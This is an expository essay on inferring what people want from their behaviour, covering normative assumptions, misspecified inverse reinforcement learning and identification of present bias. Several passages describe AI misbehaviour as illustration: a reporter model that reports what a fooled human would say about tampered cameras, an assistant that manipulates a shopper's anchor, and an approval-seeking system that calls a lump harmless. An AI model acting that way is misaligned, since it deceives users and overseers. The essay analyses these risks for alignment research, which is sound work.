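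To handle false beliefs, Evans and colleagues give the agent a probability for each possible state of the world, which it updates as it makes observations. Suppose a diner takes a long route to a café and passes a noodle shop that is closed. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or she may have wanted noodles. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, her path is most likely when she values noodles highly. If she wasn't, the path is equally likely however much she values noodles, so the learner finds out nothing about that preference.

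Evans and colleagues then checked whether people reason in the same way. In one experiment, 120 people saw a diner who had already gone to the café twice, and rated several explanations of her next trip. The highest-rated explanation was that she gave in to temptation or, when she took the long route, that she avoided it. In another experiment, 31 people explained the path to the doughnuts and 40 explained the long route, in their own words and without seeing any earlier trips. The model and the participants agreed on the three best explanations for each path.

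Both also favored explanations based on false beliefs or simple likes and dislikes over temptation in that experiment. The model has no explicit penalty for complexity, but temptation explains the path only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, such as 8 to 20, so less of the prior probability supports it. This is a form of Occam's razor, and it works here because Evans and colleagues had already chosen a short list of sensible planners.

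In a third experiment, fifty people judged the diner introduced earlier, who chose doughnuts twice and the café once, and 54% thought she preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. This match is weaker evidence than it may seem. The reported margin of error is 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split, and the usual 95% margin for fifty yes-or-no answers would be about 14 points.

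How much this agreement proves depends on what a normative assumption is. If human judgement partly defines what a person wants, a model that reproduces that judgement is close to correct by definition. If what a person wants is a fact independent of human judgement, people could share a mistake about it and the model would copy their mistake. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as one of two priorities for further work.

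### Learning the planner from data

A list of biases written by hand will leave some out, and assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues warn that if a learner attributed the graduate student's late nights to impatience, it might conclude that she enjoys them and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again. They tried to learn the planner instead of specifying its biases by hand.

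Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Its layers imitate value iteration, a standard way of finding the best policy, which repeatedly updates the value of each square using the values of the squares around it. Since every step is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust the planner when the rewards are given, or the rewards when the planner is fixed, until the output matches the person's policy.

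Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That doesn't remove the problem of opposites, because negating the planner and every reward fits all the tasks at once. They tried two ways of breaking the tie:

- **Known rewards.** The learner receives 8,000 policies from one agent, each for a different task, and for 7,000 of them it also receives the true reward. It trains the planner on those and then infers the rewards for the other 1,000.
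- **Near-rationality.** The learner receives no true rewards. It first trains the planner to imitate a perfectly rational agent on 7,000 simulated tasks, then adjusts planner and rewards together to fit the 8,000 policies.

They tested both on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. The simulated agents included a rational one, a Naive and a Sophisticated discounter, one that looked only a few steps ahead, one that was too confident that its moves would succeed, and one that was not confident enough. Each also had a noisy version, which made twelve. The score is how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward. Averaging their results over the six agents in each group gives:

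| Method | Agents without noise | Noisy agents | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume perfect rationality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained to assume noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Planner learned from a near-rational start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, no network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

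Both learned planners beat both fixed assumptions on average, but mostly because they worked well on agents both with and without noise. For agents without noise, learning the biases was almost no better than assuming perfect rationality. The clearest gains were on the two noisy discounters, where the planner learned with known rewards scored 98.5% and 98.8%, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for the network that assumed noisy rationality. The planner with the near-rational start scored 75.8% and 77.0% on these agents, about the same as that network.

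Shah and colleagues attribute the limited gains to the network. For a perfectly rational agent, an exact planner recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, while the learned planners reached 86.9% and 88.5%. They conclude that approximating the planner loses more reward than learning the biases gains, though their averages support this only for agents without noise. High scores are also easy to get, because an agent that eventually settles on the best square reveals where that square is, however strangely it got there, and a perfect planner needs little more than that to do well.

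Removing the near-rational start had a dramatic effect. Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the agent's moves after the walls had changed. These are the results for the perfectly rational agent:

| Method | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner, near-rational start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

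The method without a normative assumption predicted behaviour best but learned almost nothing useful about what the agent wanted. Low prediction scores are partly due to squares where several moves are equally good. Shah and colleagues also penalised large weights in the network, which is a rough preference for simple planners, and let rewards depend only on the square, which prevents the learner from directly rewarding whatever the agent does. Neither was enough to make up for the missing assumption.

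All twelve agents were simulated, and 8,000 complete policies are far more than anyone could collect from one person. Known rewards would be even harder to obtain, because someone would first have to decide what the person wanted in 7,000 tasks, and that decision would already contain the normative assumption.

### What happens when the assumption is wrong

The main objection to adding assumptions is that a wrong one misleads the learner. No existing model predicts human behavior exactly, so how wrong can a model be before the inferred reward becomes useless? In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) answer this question for learners with unlimited data. Let $f$ be the planner the learner assumes and $g$ the person's actual planner. The person's true reward $R^*$ produces the policy $g(R^*)$, and the learner returns some reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h)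 = g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate ask whether $R_h$ has the same best policies as $R^*$ or, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

| The learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None |
| Noisy rationality (Boltzmann) | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only the wrong amount of noise |
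| Reward plus entropy (maximum causal entropy) | No simple description | Only the wrong weight on entropy |

Assuming noisy rationality is much safer than assuming perfect rationality. The learner treats the most frequent action as the best one, so it doesn't matter how the person's mistakes are distributed as long as they are less common than her best choice. But the assumption fails for habitual mistakes, which are the main reason for wanting a better model. For example, a procrastinator watches television most evenings although revising would be better for her, and a smoker who wants to quit still smokes every day.

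None of the three models tolerates an error in the discount factor or in the learner's model of how actions change the world. That paper used a pass-or-fail test for rewards, so it counted slight and severe errors the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of the error on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies in the same order, to 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the discount factor or the model of how actions change the world is wrong by any amount, the error cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. If we picture the two rewards as arrows, with irrelevant differences removed, a distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees between them.

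An invented example shows how a tiny error can matter so much. Suppose a person discounts each step by 0.90 and doesn't care about a certain room, which she always leaves one step after entering. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91, it could infer a reward of 100 for entering and a penalty of 109.89 for leaving, which cancel because $0.91 \times 109.89 = 100$. These values predict her indifference perfectly. But at her real discount factor, the discounted penalty is only 98.90, so software that plans with the inferred reward and that factor gains 1.10 per visit. It will keep sending her into the room, even if that means giving up something she wants that is worth less than 1.10.

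A preference for small or sparse rewards would have prevented this, because a reward of zero for the room fits equally well. Skalse and Abate similarly suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is still allowed. So a simplicity penalty may limit the effects of a slightly wrong planner, even if it can't identify the right one.

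Errors in the observed policy are also dangerous. For any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small change in the policy can make the learner infer nearly the opposite of the true reward. A noisily rational person who values cake 0.01 more than salad picks cake 50.25% of the time. If she values it 0.01 less, she picks it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. The danger is smaller than the theorem suggests, because its measure of error ignores the strength of a preference, and she would lose only 0.01 by getting the wrong dish. On this measure, a wrong guess about the amount of noise is harmless, however large the mistake.

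### When a better model gives a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a negative result. They measure the gap between the assumed and true policies by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between its inferred and true parameters. They prove that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the divergence can be arbitrarily small in every state and for every reward while the squared error exceeds half its maximum. This is true even if every observed action was the most likely one.

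The proof by Hong and colleagues changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. For example, a driver might be unusually likely to steer at precisely 12.31 degrees, in a band so narrow that it hardly affects the overall distribution. If that angle is in the data, this small difference can determine which reward looks most probable. Hong and colleagues consider such cases too contrived to be likely in practice.

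They then give a condition that prevents it. If the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with constant $c$, the expected squared error in the reward is at most $2/c$ times the average divergence between the two policies. With $c = 2$, a divergence of 0.01 allows a squared error of 0.01. Intuitively, the condition fails if increasing a reward can make an action less attractive at first and then more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues admit that even some simple navigation problems violate the condition.

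From this they derive limits for particular biases. When the assumed and true discount factors are $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$, there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, and no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|.$$

With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, this limit comes to about 9. By comparison, a policy that always takes one action has a divergence of only 1.6 from one that chooses among all five at random. To guarantee a divergence below 0.1, the learner would need to know the discount factor to within about 0.0001. The true divergence may be much smaller than the limit, but the limit alone gives little assurance of that.

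This result seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, who found that no error in the discount factor is safe. The two results differ in which rewards the learner considers. If the learner can give each transition between states any reward at all, some changes to the reward don't affect behaviour. The probability of each action is constant under those changes, so strong concavity fails. Hong and colleagues exclude such changes by assuming that the data determine a single set of parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real problems. They also object to measuring error by squared distance, because a reward that favours cake over salad by 0.01 is close to one that favours salad over cake by 0.01, even though the preferences are opposite.

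The experiments by Hong and colleagues fit their more hopeful result. In three small grids, the learner inferred how much an agent valued a goal when the agent either underestimated the chance of slipping or was short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad, the learner inferred where the pad was. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing, trained a policy to imitate them, and found that these players tended not to allow properly for gravity and to crash before moving far enough sideways. As the assumed model of the player came closer to this human policy, the error in the inferred position shrank, and no small error in the model produced a huge error in the reward. However, the learner had to infer only one number in each case. A person's values would involve many more, and there would be more ways for different rewards to produce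 the same behaviour.

### Biases that reveal more than rationality does

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a learner can infer an agent's reward better from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour, if it has the right model of the irrationality. They simulated eight types of irrationality, including noise, optimism and several kinds of short-sightedness, in 20 random environments with 64 possible rewards each. Seven of the eight types had some setting at which a learner with the correct model inferred the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational agent.

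A perfectly rational agent does the same thing for many different rewards. If the student always picks the better evening, she picks television every time, whether it is slightly better than revision or vastly better. If she is noisily rational, how often she picks revision shows how strongly she prefers television. Chan and colleagues prove that, in some choices between two options, a noisy agent's policy identifies its reward exactly while a rational agent's reveals nothing about it.

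They found the same effect with simulated drivers who could each have one of four rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whichever reward they had, so their behaviour supplied only 0.004 of the 1.386 units of information needed to tell the four rewards apart. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if their reward gave enough weight to speed. Their behaviour supplied 0.696 units, about as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

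The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume that agents with other biases were noisily rational, it often gave the true reward a lower probability after seeing their behaviour than before. In one grid, a short-sighted agent walked to a small reward nearby because it couldn't see the large one further off. The learner inferred that the two rewards were worth nearly the same.

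In these simulations, however, an approximate model was often good enough. If the learner assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, in many cases it still did much better than by assuming noisy rationality. It also did better than by assuming noisy rationality even when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, treating an agent that ignored everything beyond a few steps as one that discounted heavily, or the reverse. Chan and colleagues don't give a general limit on how wrong the strength can be, and the tolerable error varied with the bias.

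Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody has an independent record of what real people want. Experimenters could ask their subjects, but they would have to assume which biases affect the answers, and the experiment would not reveal a wrong assumption.

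## Simpler explanations that fit the same behaviour

Nobody would believe that the student wants nothing or that she always does what she hates most, and an engineer whose learner returned one of the degenerate pairs would know that something had gone wrong. A wrong explanation that sounds reasonable is more dangerous, because nobody has a reason to check it. Each of the four cases in this section compares an explanation that many people would accept with a plausible rival that predicts the same behaviour and is often shorter.

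### A donor who gives when people are watching

Kokotajlo describes someone who says he cares about the poor but gives little, gives where others can see, and gives to charities that achieve little. Perhaps he does want the poor to be better off, but forgets to set up a regular payment, remembers only when a colleague passes round a collection, and never looks up which charities work. Or perhaps he wants other people, and himself, to believe that he cares, and this single desire explains all three patterns. If we prefer the second explanation because it is much simpler, and so conclude that he doesn't really care, we are using Occam's razor to infer what he wants. Kokotajlo therefore doesn't see the case as a counterexample to his hypothesis, though he says he could be persuaded otherwise.

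The tie is exact only if the lapses reproduce what the man would do in every situation. Suppose he learned in private that his favourite charity wastes its money. If he wants to help the poor, he should switch to another charity. If he doesn't, anyone who believes he cares about the poor has to add another lapse, such as inertia, which makes their explanation longer.

Which explanation of a man's charitable giving is shorter depends on the rest of his behaviour. Suppose a want takes 20 bits to describe and a lapse takes 15. If we describe only his giving, concern for the poor with three lapses takes 65 bits and a desire for esteem takes 20, so a simplicity prior favours esteem by about 35 trillion to one. But the description has to cover the whole person. If he also misses dental appointments, copies his colleagues' choices and never reads reviews, the description already includes the lapses,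 and concern for the poor adds only 20 bits, the same as esteem. If he also dresses and talks to impress people, the description already includes the desire for esteem, so esteem is again the shorter explanation.

The simpler explanation is most convincing when the lapses are confined to one area. If a man remembers every birthday and spends an hour comparing kettles, but becomes forgetful and incurious when the poor are concerned, he is probably making excuses. A simplicity prior is useful here because it lowers the probability of an explanation for each separate excuse it requires.

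Suppose a donor cares about the poor, but his assistant acts as if he wants esteem. It will get his name onto donor lists for the smallest possible sum and keep bad news about the charities from him, which harms both him and the poor. If he wants esteem and the assistant serves the poor instead, it will give his money away anonymously and he will get nothing he wanted.

He may want both to help the poor and to be seen giving. Suppose he gives £40 when a list of names goes round and £2 to a collection box that nobody watches. The £2 suggests he has some concern for the poor, but a penalty that sets small weights to zero could remove that concern from the inferred reward, just as a penalty removed the commuter's slight dislike of the café.

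### Impatience, present bias or doubt

The student who relaxes instead of revising may be impatient or present-biased. Impatience means she consistently cares less about the future. Economists describe the difference with the usual discount factor $\delta$ and a present-bias factor $\beta$, which multiplies all future rewards and is 1 for someone without the bias.

Economists study such people with dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person repeatedly chooses among a few options, looks ahead to the consequences, and is influenced by random factors the analyst can't observe. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that choices alone reveal neither $\beta$ nor $\delta$. Once the analyst sets the utility of one reference action to zero, there is exactly one set of utilities for any $\beta$ and $\delta$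 that reproduces all the choice probabilities.

The proof works backwards from the last period, as an invented two-period example shows. In the first period, a student either revises for an exam, which leaves her prepared, or relaxes, which leaves her unprepared. In the second period, she sits the exam or skips it. Relaxing and skipping are the reference actions. She revises half the time, and she sits the exam 95% of the time if she is prepared and half the time if she isn't.

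Nothing follows the exam, so discounting doesn't affect her choice there, and the analyst can read off her second-period utilities directly. In this type of model, the value of reaching a state is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that she then takes the reference action. Being prepared is worth $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$ and being unprepared is worth $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$, a difference of 2.30. In the first period, the logarithm of her odds of revising equals the utility of revising, $u$, plus the discounted value of being prepared. Her odds are even, so the logarithm is zero:

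$$0 = u + \beta\delta \times 2.30.$$

Some $u$ satisfies the equation whatever the analyst assumes about $\beta$ and $\delta$. The analyst also doesn't know her beliefs. If she thinks revising will leave her prepared only with probability $q$, the last term becomes $\beta\delta q \times 2.30$. All the readings in the table fit her choices exactly.

| Reading | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | $q$ | Cost of revising | Chance she would revise if it cost nothing |
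|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, but hates revising | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.30 | 91% |
| Impatient | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.15 | 76% |
| Present-biased | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 76% |
| Doubts that revising works | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 76% |
| Never looks ahead | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

A tutor who made revision painless could rule out some of these readings, but would learn nothing about whether the student is impatient, present-biased or doubtful. Yet each of these calls for different help. The doubtful student needs evidence that revision works. The present-biased one might welcome something that commits her to her plan: if we judge by how she sees things a week earlier, revising costs her 1.15 and brings her 2.30. The impatient one gains nothing from a push, since she values that 2.30 at only 1.15. (Judging the present-biased student by her earlier view, and not by how she feels on the evening, is itself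 a normative assumption.)

Simplicity is a poor guide here. Impatience takes one parameter and present bias takes two, so impatience has the shorter description in any language that treats the absence of bias as the default. A penalty on the sum of absolute rewards does worse if the learner can also choose the discount factors. The second-period rewards are the same on every reading, so the penalty is lowest for a student who never looks ahead, because her cost of revising is zero. That reading leaves out her concern for the exam, and software that relied on it would have no reason to help her prepare.

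Economists usually pick a plausible discount factor in advance. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) gives 0.95 as a typical choice, although estimates vary substantially between settings and populations. If we assume a discount factor of 0.95 and no bias, the student's estimated dislike of revising is 2.19, so she appears to hate it.

Economists can do better with an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some change affects a person's future utility but not her present utility. Suppose the student takes a second course that is just as unpleasant to revise for. She sits that exam 95% of the time if prepared and 80% of the time if unprepared, so being prepared is worth only 1.39 more. If she revises for this course 38.7% of the time, the logarithm of her odds is −0.46, which gives a second equation. The only solution to both equations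 is that revising lowers her present utility by 1.15 and she gives the future half weight. The analyst still can't tell whether the half comes from impatience, present bias or doubt.

Longer horizons allow more to be learned, but not always enough to determine how someone discounts the future. Abbring and Daljord show that, for someone without present bias, one exclusion restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, sometimes more than one. They also report a result by Norets and Tang that if the analyst assumes almost nothing about the random influences, every discount factor from 0 to 1 remains possible. Abbring and colleagues need two restrictions to reduce $\beta$ and $\delta$ to a finite set of pairs. Even then, in simulations with three periods, they could estimate the product $\beta\delta$ precisely but not the two numbers separately, because the two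 are almost interchangeable in the equations.

Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, reports that changes in choice probabilities over time can identify $\beta$, $\delta$ and utilities for someone who foresees her own bias and faces a final period. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Abbring and colleagues, because the theorem lets utilities differ freely from one period to the next, and any method that succeeds with the same data must restrict them somehow.

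None of this separates beliefs from preferences. Researchers usually assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which rules out the doubtful student from the start. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study that instead inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve. The study's researchers could assume that a server wants to win the game, but few decisions outside sport have such an obvious goal.

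Abbring and colleagues think economists should look instead for preference reversals, which present bias can explain and steady impatience can't. Another sign of present bias is giving up future options for no immediate benefit, for example by locking away savings. The absence of this sign doesn't rule out present bias, because a naive discounter, who doesn't foresee her own reversals, has no reason to restrict her future choices.

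### Anchoring treated as taste

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A learner could treat this effect, called anchoring, as a preference.

Suppose a shopper writes down a number $n$ between 0 and 99 and then offers $10 + 0.1n$ dollars for a bottle of wine. The wine may be worth that amount to her, and she offers what it is worth. Or its worth to her may be fixed, and the number distorts her offer. Both explanations predict exactly the same offers, so observing more of them could not show which is correct.

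The anchoring explanation moves $0.1n$ from the reward to the planner, but it must also specify which number would leave her offer undistorted. If that number is 0, the wine is worth 10 dollars and every other number pushes her offer up. If it is 50, the wine is worth 15 dollars and numbers below 50 push her offer down. Picking one of a hundred numbers takes 6.6 bits, unless a general rule settles it. The taste explanation doesn't need this choice, so it is a little shorter.

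Armstrong and Mindermann ask why anchoring should be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and why by those percentages. Both explanations have to include the percentages, because they are part of the policy. The undistorted number is not in the policy, so it is a small example of the extra information that Armstrong and Mindermann think the intended pair needs.

If the wine is worth 15 dollars and the shopper has just written down the number 80, an assistant that mistakes anchoring for taste will let her pay up to 18 dollars. It also has an incentive to manipulate her, because showing her the number 99 would raise the apparent worth of any bottle to 19.90 dollars, and this is easier than finding her a better wine. The opposite mistake is also possible. If $n$ is the age of the wine and she enjoys drinking something old, an assistant that corrects for the number will deprive her of something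 she enjoys.

People agree more about the social security number example than about many other supposed errors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of them. To infer the intended pair, a learner therefore has to be told whose judgement to follow, and whether to use their judgement from before or after they hear such arguments.

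### What a rater approves and what is good for them

Many AI systems learn from ratings, which raise a similar problem. A patient who rates medical advice may want to be healthy but misjudge which advice will help. Or he may want advice he approves of, in which case his ratings contain no mistakes. If the first explanation fully describes his mistakes, both explanations predict the same ratings.

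Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study a related problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. Engineers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will record, then search for actions whose predicted recordings look good. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may contain the information that the recordings are false. To extract it, the engineers train another component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is going on.

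The reporter could be a direct translator, which looks up the answer in the prediction model's representation of the world and puts it into words, or a human simulator, which works out what a person who saw the recordings would say. The two give the same answer whenever the recordings show the truth. If the engineers train the reporter only on such cases, both fit the training data equally well. Their answers differ when someone tampers with the cameras, because the human simulator will then report that all is well.

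Errors in the training data favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 50 wrong because the recordings are misleading. A perfect human simulator predicts all 1,000 labels, while a direct translator fails to predict those 50. If we treat the 50 mismatches as random errors, encoding them takes about 286 bits. A preference for the shortest account of the labels would therefore favour the human simulator even if its program were 250 bits longer than the translator's.

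Either program could be shorter. The human simulator needs a model of a person, while the direct translator needs a dictionary between the prediction model's concepts and ours. The dictionary may be short if the concepts are similar, but it could grow as prediction models become larger and their concepts less like ours, while the model of a person would stay the same size. A simplicity penalty could therefore produce an honest reporter in tests on a small model and a misleading one on a large model.

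A system that pursues approval will tell a patient that a lump is harmless if he likes to hear that. But sometimes approval is what matters. If he is rating jokes, being amused is most of the point, so overriding his ratings to improve his sense of humour wouldn't help anyone.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

In these four cases the learner considers the right explanation. If it doesn't, more data can make it more confident in a wrong one. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* showed that under certain conditions a Bayesian learner with a wrong model ends up with all its belief on a set of hypotheses, roughly those whose predictions come closest to the truth. If the set contains several hypotheses, the learner may never settle on how to divide its belief among them.

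Suppose a learner assumes that the student has a probability of either 3/4 or 1/4 of revising each evening. She actually decides by tossing a coin, so both hypotheses are equally wrong. Each evening of revision multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and each evening off divides them by three. If the learner starts with even odds and the student revises on 55 evenings out of 100, the odds in favour of 3/4 become $3^{10}$, or 59,049, to one. A later run of evenings off could make the learner just as confident in 1/4.

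In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans show how this can make a learner miss something a person values. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. Working gives her a reward of $-1$, finishing gives her a reward of $R$, and each day of delay reduces the reward for finishing very slightly. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day. After six days of waiting, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise is very confident that $R$ is less than 1, so that the task isn't worth doing. Software that acted on this conclusion on day six might cancel the task.

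When Alice finally does the work, the estimate returns almost to where it started, because the learner now attributes her whole record to noise. A version that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care. The first six days therefore don't show that Alice is indifferent. The first learner became confident of that because its model left out procrastination, which is equivalent to giving it a prior probability of zero. An ordinary simplicity prior would make procrastination less probable at the start, but evidence could still raise its probability.

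Steinhardt and Evans list other omissions that lead to equally plausible mistakes. For example, if the model leaves out forgetting, someone who keeps forgetting his passwords will seem to enjoy resetting them. The data can be incomplete too. A website may record that a student reads course notes every day but not that she passes the exam and gets an internship, so the learner has no data on why she reads them.

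A wrong explanation can predict better than one that is nearly right. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that thinks he enjoys boring tasks will be right on 99 days, while one that understands his goal but gets two days wrong will be right on only 98. If a shortcut to the goal then appears, the first learner will wrongly expect him to carry on with the boring task.

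People who study for an exam study differently from people who like reading, so closer observation might reveal the goal. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but warn against relying on it, because a model with the right structure may not predict best. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet for a long time the models that best predicted the next word mostly ignored it. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that a learner might concentrate on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what happens on day 100.

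In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano argues that better prediction won't solve the problem of inferring what people want. Even with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, he thinks that finding any reasonable approximation to what she wants remains wide open. A perfectly accurate model of her would only let a machine imitate her. To do better than she does, it must identify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of her errors "the main affair".

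Simple models of error have worked so far because engineers have used them for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another. Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that describing how people depart from rationality is any easier than describing their behaviour completely. The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis could still be true, because it allows the intended pair to be very long. But he adds that if we did find a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is short to describe but leaves out almost everything that people would say they care about.

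Adding more biases to the model makes false confidence less likely but leaves more explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. Once the model includes procrastination, the learner no longer infers that Alice is indifferent, but it can't infer that she cares either. An engineer who then adds a strong simplicity prior to get a definite answer may bring back the original mistake.

### Lapses or excuses

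The learner faces much the same choice with Alice and the donor. Each may have a want that their behaviour seldom shows, and the learner can either keep the want and add some lapses or drop both. Many people would say that Alice procrastinates and that the donor is fooling himself. A penalty on length favours dropping the want in both cases, which removes a flattering story about the donor but also something that Alice values.

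The simpler explanation of a donor's behaviour can also be wrong. Suppose a hundred donors have identical policies and all profess to care about the poor, but seventy want esteem, while thirty do care and have lapses. A learner that always chooses the shorter explanation, esteem, will be wrong about thirty of them, and one that accepts what they profess will be wrong about seventy. Since the policies are identical, no method that uses only behaviour can be expected to get more than seventy right. The policies also don't show how many donors have each motive.

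## Whether other kinds of evidence can separate the explanations

Nobody can tell the hundred donors apart by their behavior, but brain scans might show that thirty of them think about the poor when they give. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems cover only policies, so they don't rule this out. But a planner-reward pair predicts nothing about a brain scan without an added assumption about how wants show up in brains. Other kinds of evidence also need added assumptions, some much easier to accept than others.

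### More environments

Amin and Singh's procedure for inferring rewards from many environments assumes that the agent is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that watching an agent of unknown rationality in many tasks need not help. We can see why by running the procedure on an invented agent that always picks the option it likes least.

Suppose the beach is worth 1 to this agent, the park 0.7 and the office 0. When offered pairs of places, the agent chooses the office over both of the others and the park over the beach, so the experimenter concludes that the office is the best place and the beach the worst. She then offers the park against a gamble that leads to the office with probability $q$ and to the beach otherwise. The gamble is worth $1 - q$ to the agent, so it takes the gamble once $1 - q$ falls below 0.7, which happens when $q$ passes 0.3. The experimenter records values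 of 1 for the office, 0.3 for the park and 0 for the beach, each of which is 1 minus the true value. An optimal agent with the recorded values would make the same choices in every possible environment, so testing the agent in more environments would never expose the error.

Observing a person in more environments can reveal irrationality that is less thorough. The diner who orders salad in advance and cake at the counter can't be optimal if her reward depends only on the dish, but she may be rational if it also depends on where she orders. The experimenter can use extra environments to learn what she wants only by limiting what her reward can depend on and assuming something about how she plans in all of them.

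*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to remove ambiguity. It discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and the person can help the machine infer the reward. Even with this help, ambiguity remains if there is only one environment. A person who is teaching has a reason to choose informative actions, but the machine still needs an accurate model of how she chooses them.

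### What people say about themselves

People also talk about their wants and their mistakes. In the exchange between Kokotajlo and Armstrong, a commenter argued that this evidence might rule out the degenerate pairs. Someone who says she would be exercising instead of watching television if she were more rational is describing her own planner and reward. Physicists get no such testimony about how to divide the natural world into laws and initial conditions, so people may be easier to study in this respect. The commenter thought a simplicity prior could then work up to a point, in situations like those already observed, but expected the theorems still to apply to a mind picked at random from all possible minds.

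Armstrong replied that saying this is a speech act, and that a learner needs some way of knowing whether the speaker is telling the truth. A policy specifies what a person says as well as what she does. If she follows a fixed routine, the routine includes saying that she wants to exercise. If she always does what she hates most, she says it because she hates saying it. The degenerate pairs therefore predict her words perfectly, so her words count against them only if the learner assumes that people's statements tend to match what they want.

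If the learner assumes that a statement about wants is true four times out of five, whatever the speaker wants, each independent statement favours the reading it supports by four to one, or 2 bits. Ten of them would cancel a 20-bit preference for a simpler explanation. But ten statements from one person are hardly independent. A donor who wants esteem, for example, will say that he cares about the poor every time he is asked. If one person in five consistently misdescribes what she wants, and the rest are always accurate, everything a single person says gives odds of at most four to one.

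Even sincere people give unstable answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that the order of survey questions changes how people assess their own values, and that people are partly unaware of their own biases. If the student says on Monday that she wants a good mark and on Thursday that she never cared about it, a learner needs some way to choose between the two statements.

Still, almost everyone makes the mild normative assumption that people are usually sincere, and it counts heavily against the absurd readings. It is less useful for choosing between plausible explanations. The student has little reason to lie to a study planner when she says she keeps meaning to revise, so her words are fairly good evidence that she is procrastinating. The donor's words are weaker evidence, because saying he cares about the poor is a good way to win esteem whether he cares or not.

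### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show how an agent's internal workings could help separate the explanations. Alice has to call or fold against Bob, and the hand ends with her decision. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, and she holds two more kings. Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens, one of the 990 pairs he could hold, but he has been playing very confidently.

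Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and expect to lose. In this hand, one reward function is the exact negation of the other. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each possibility:

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
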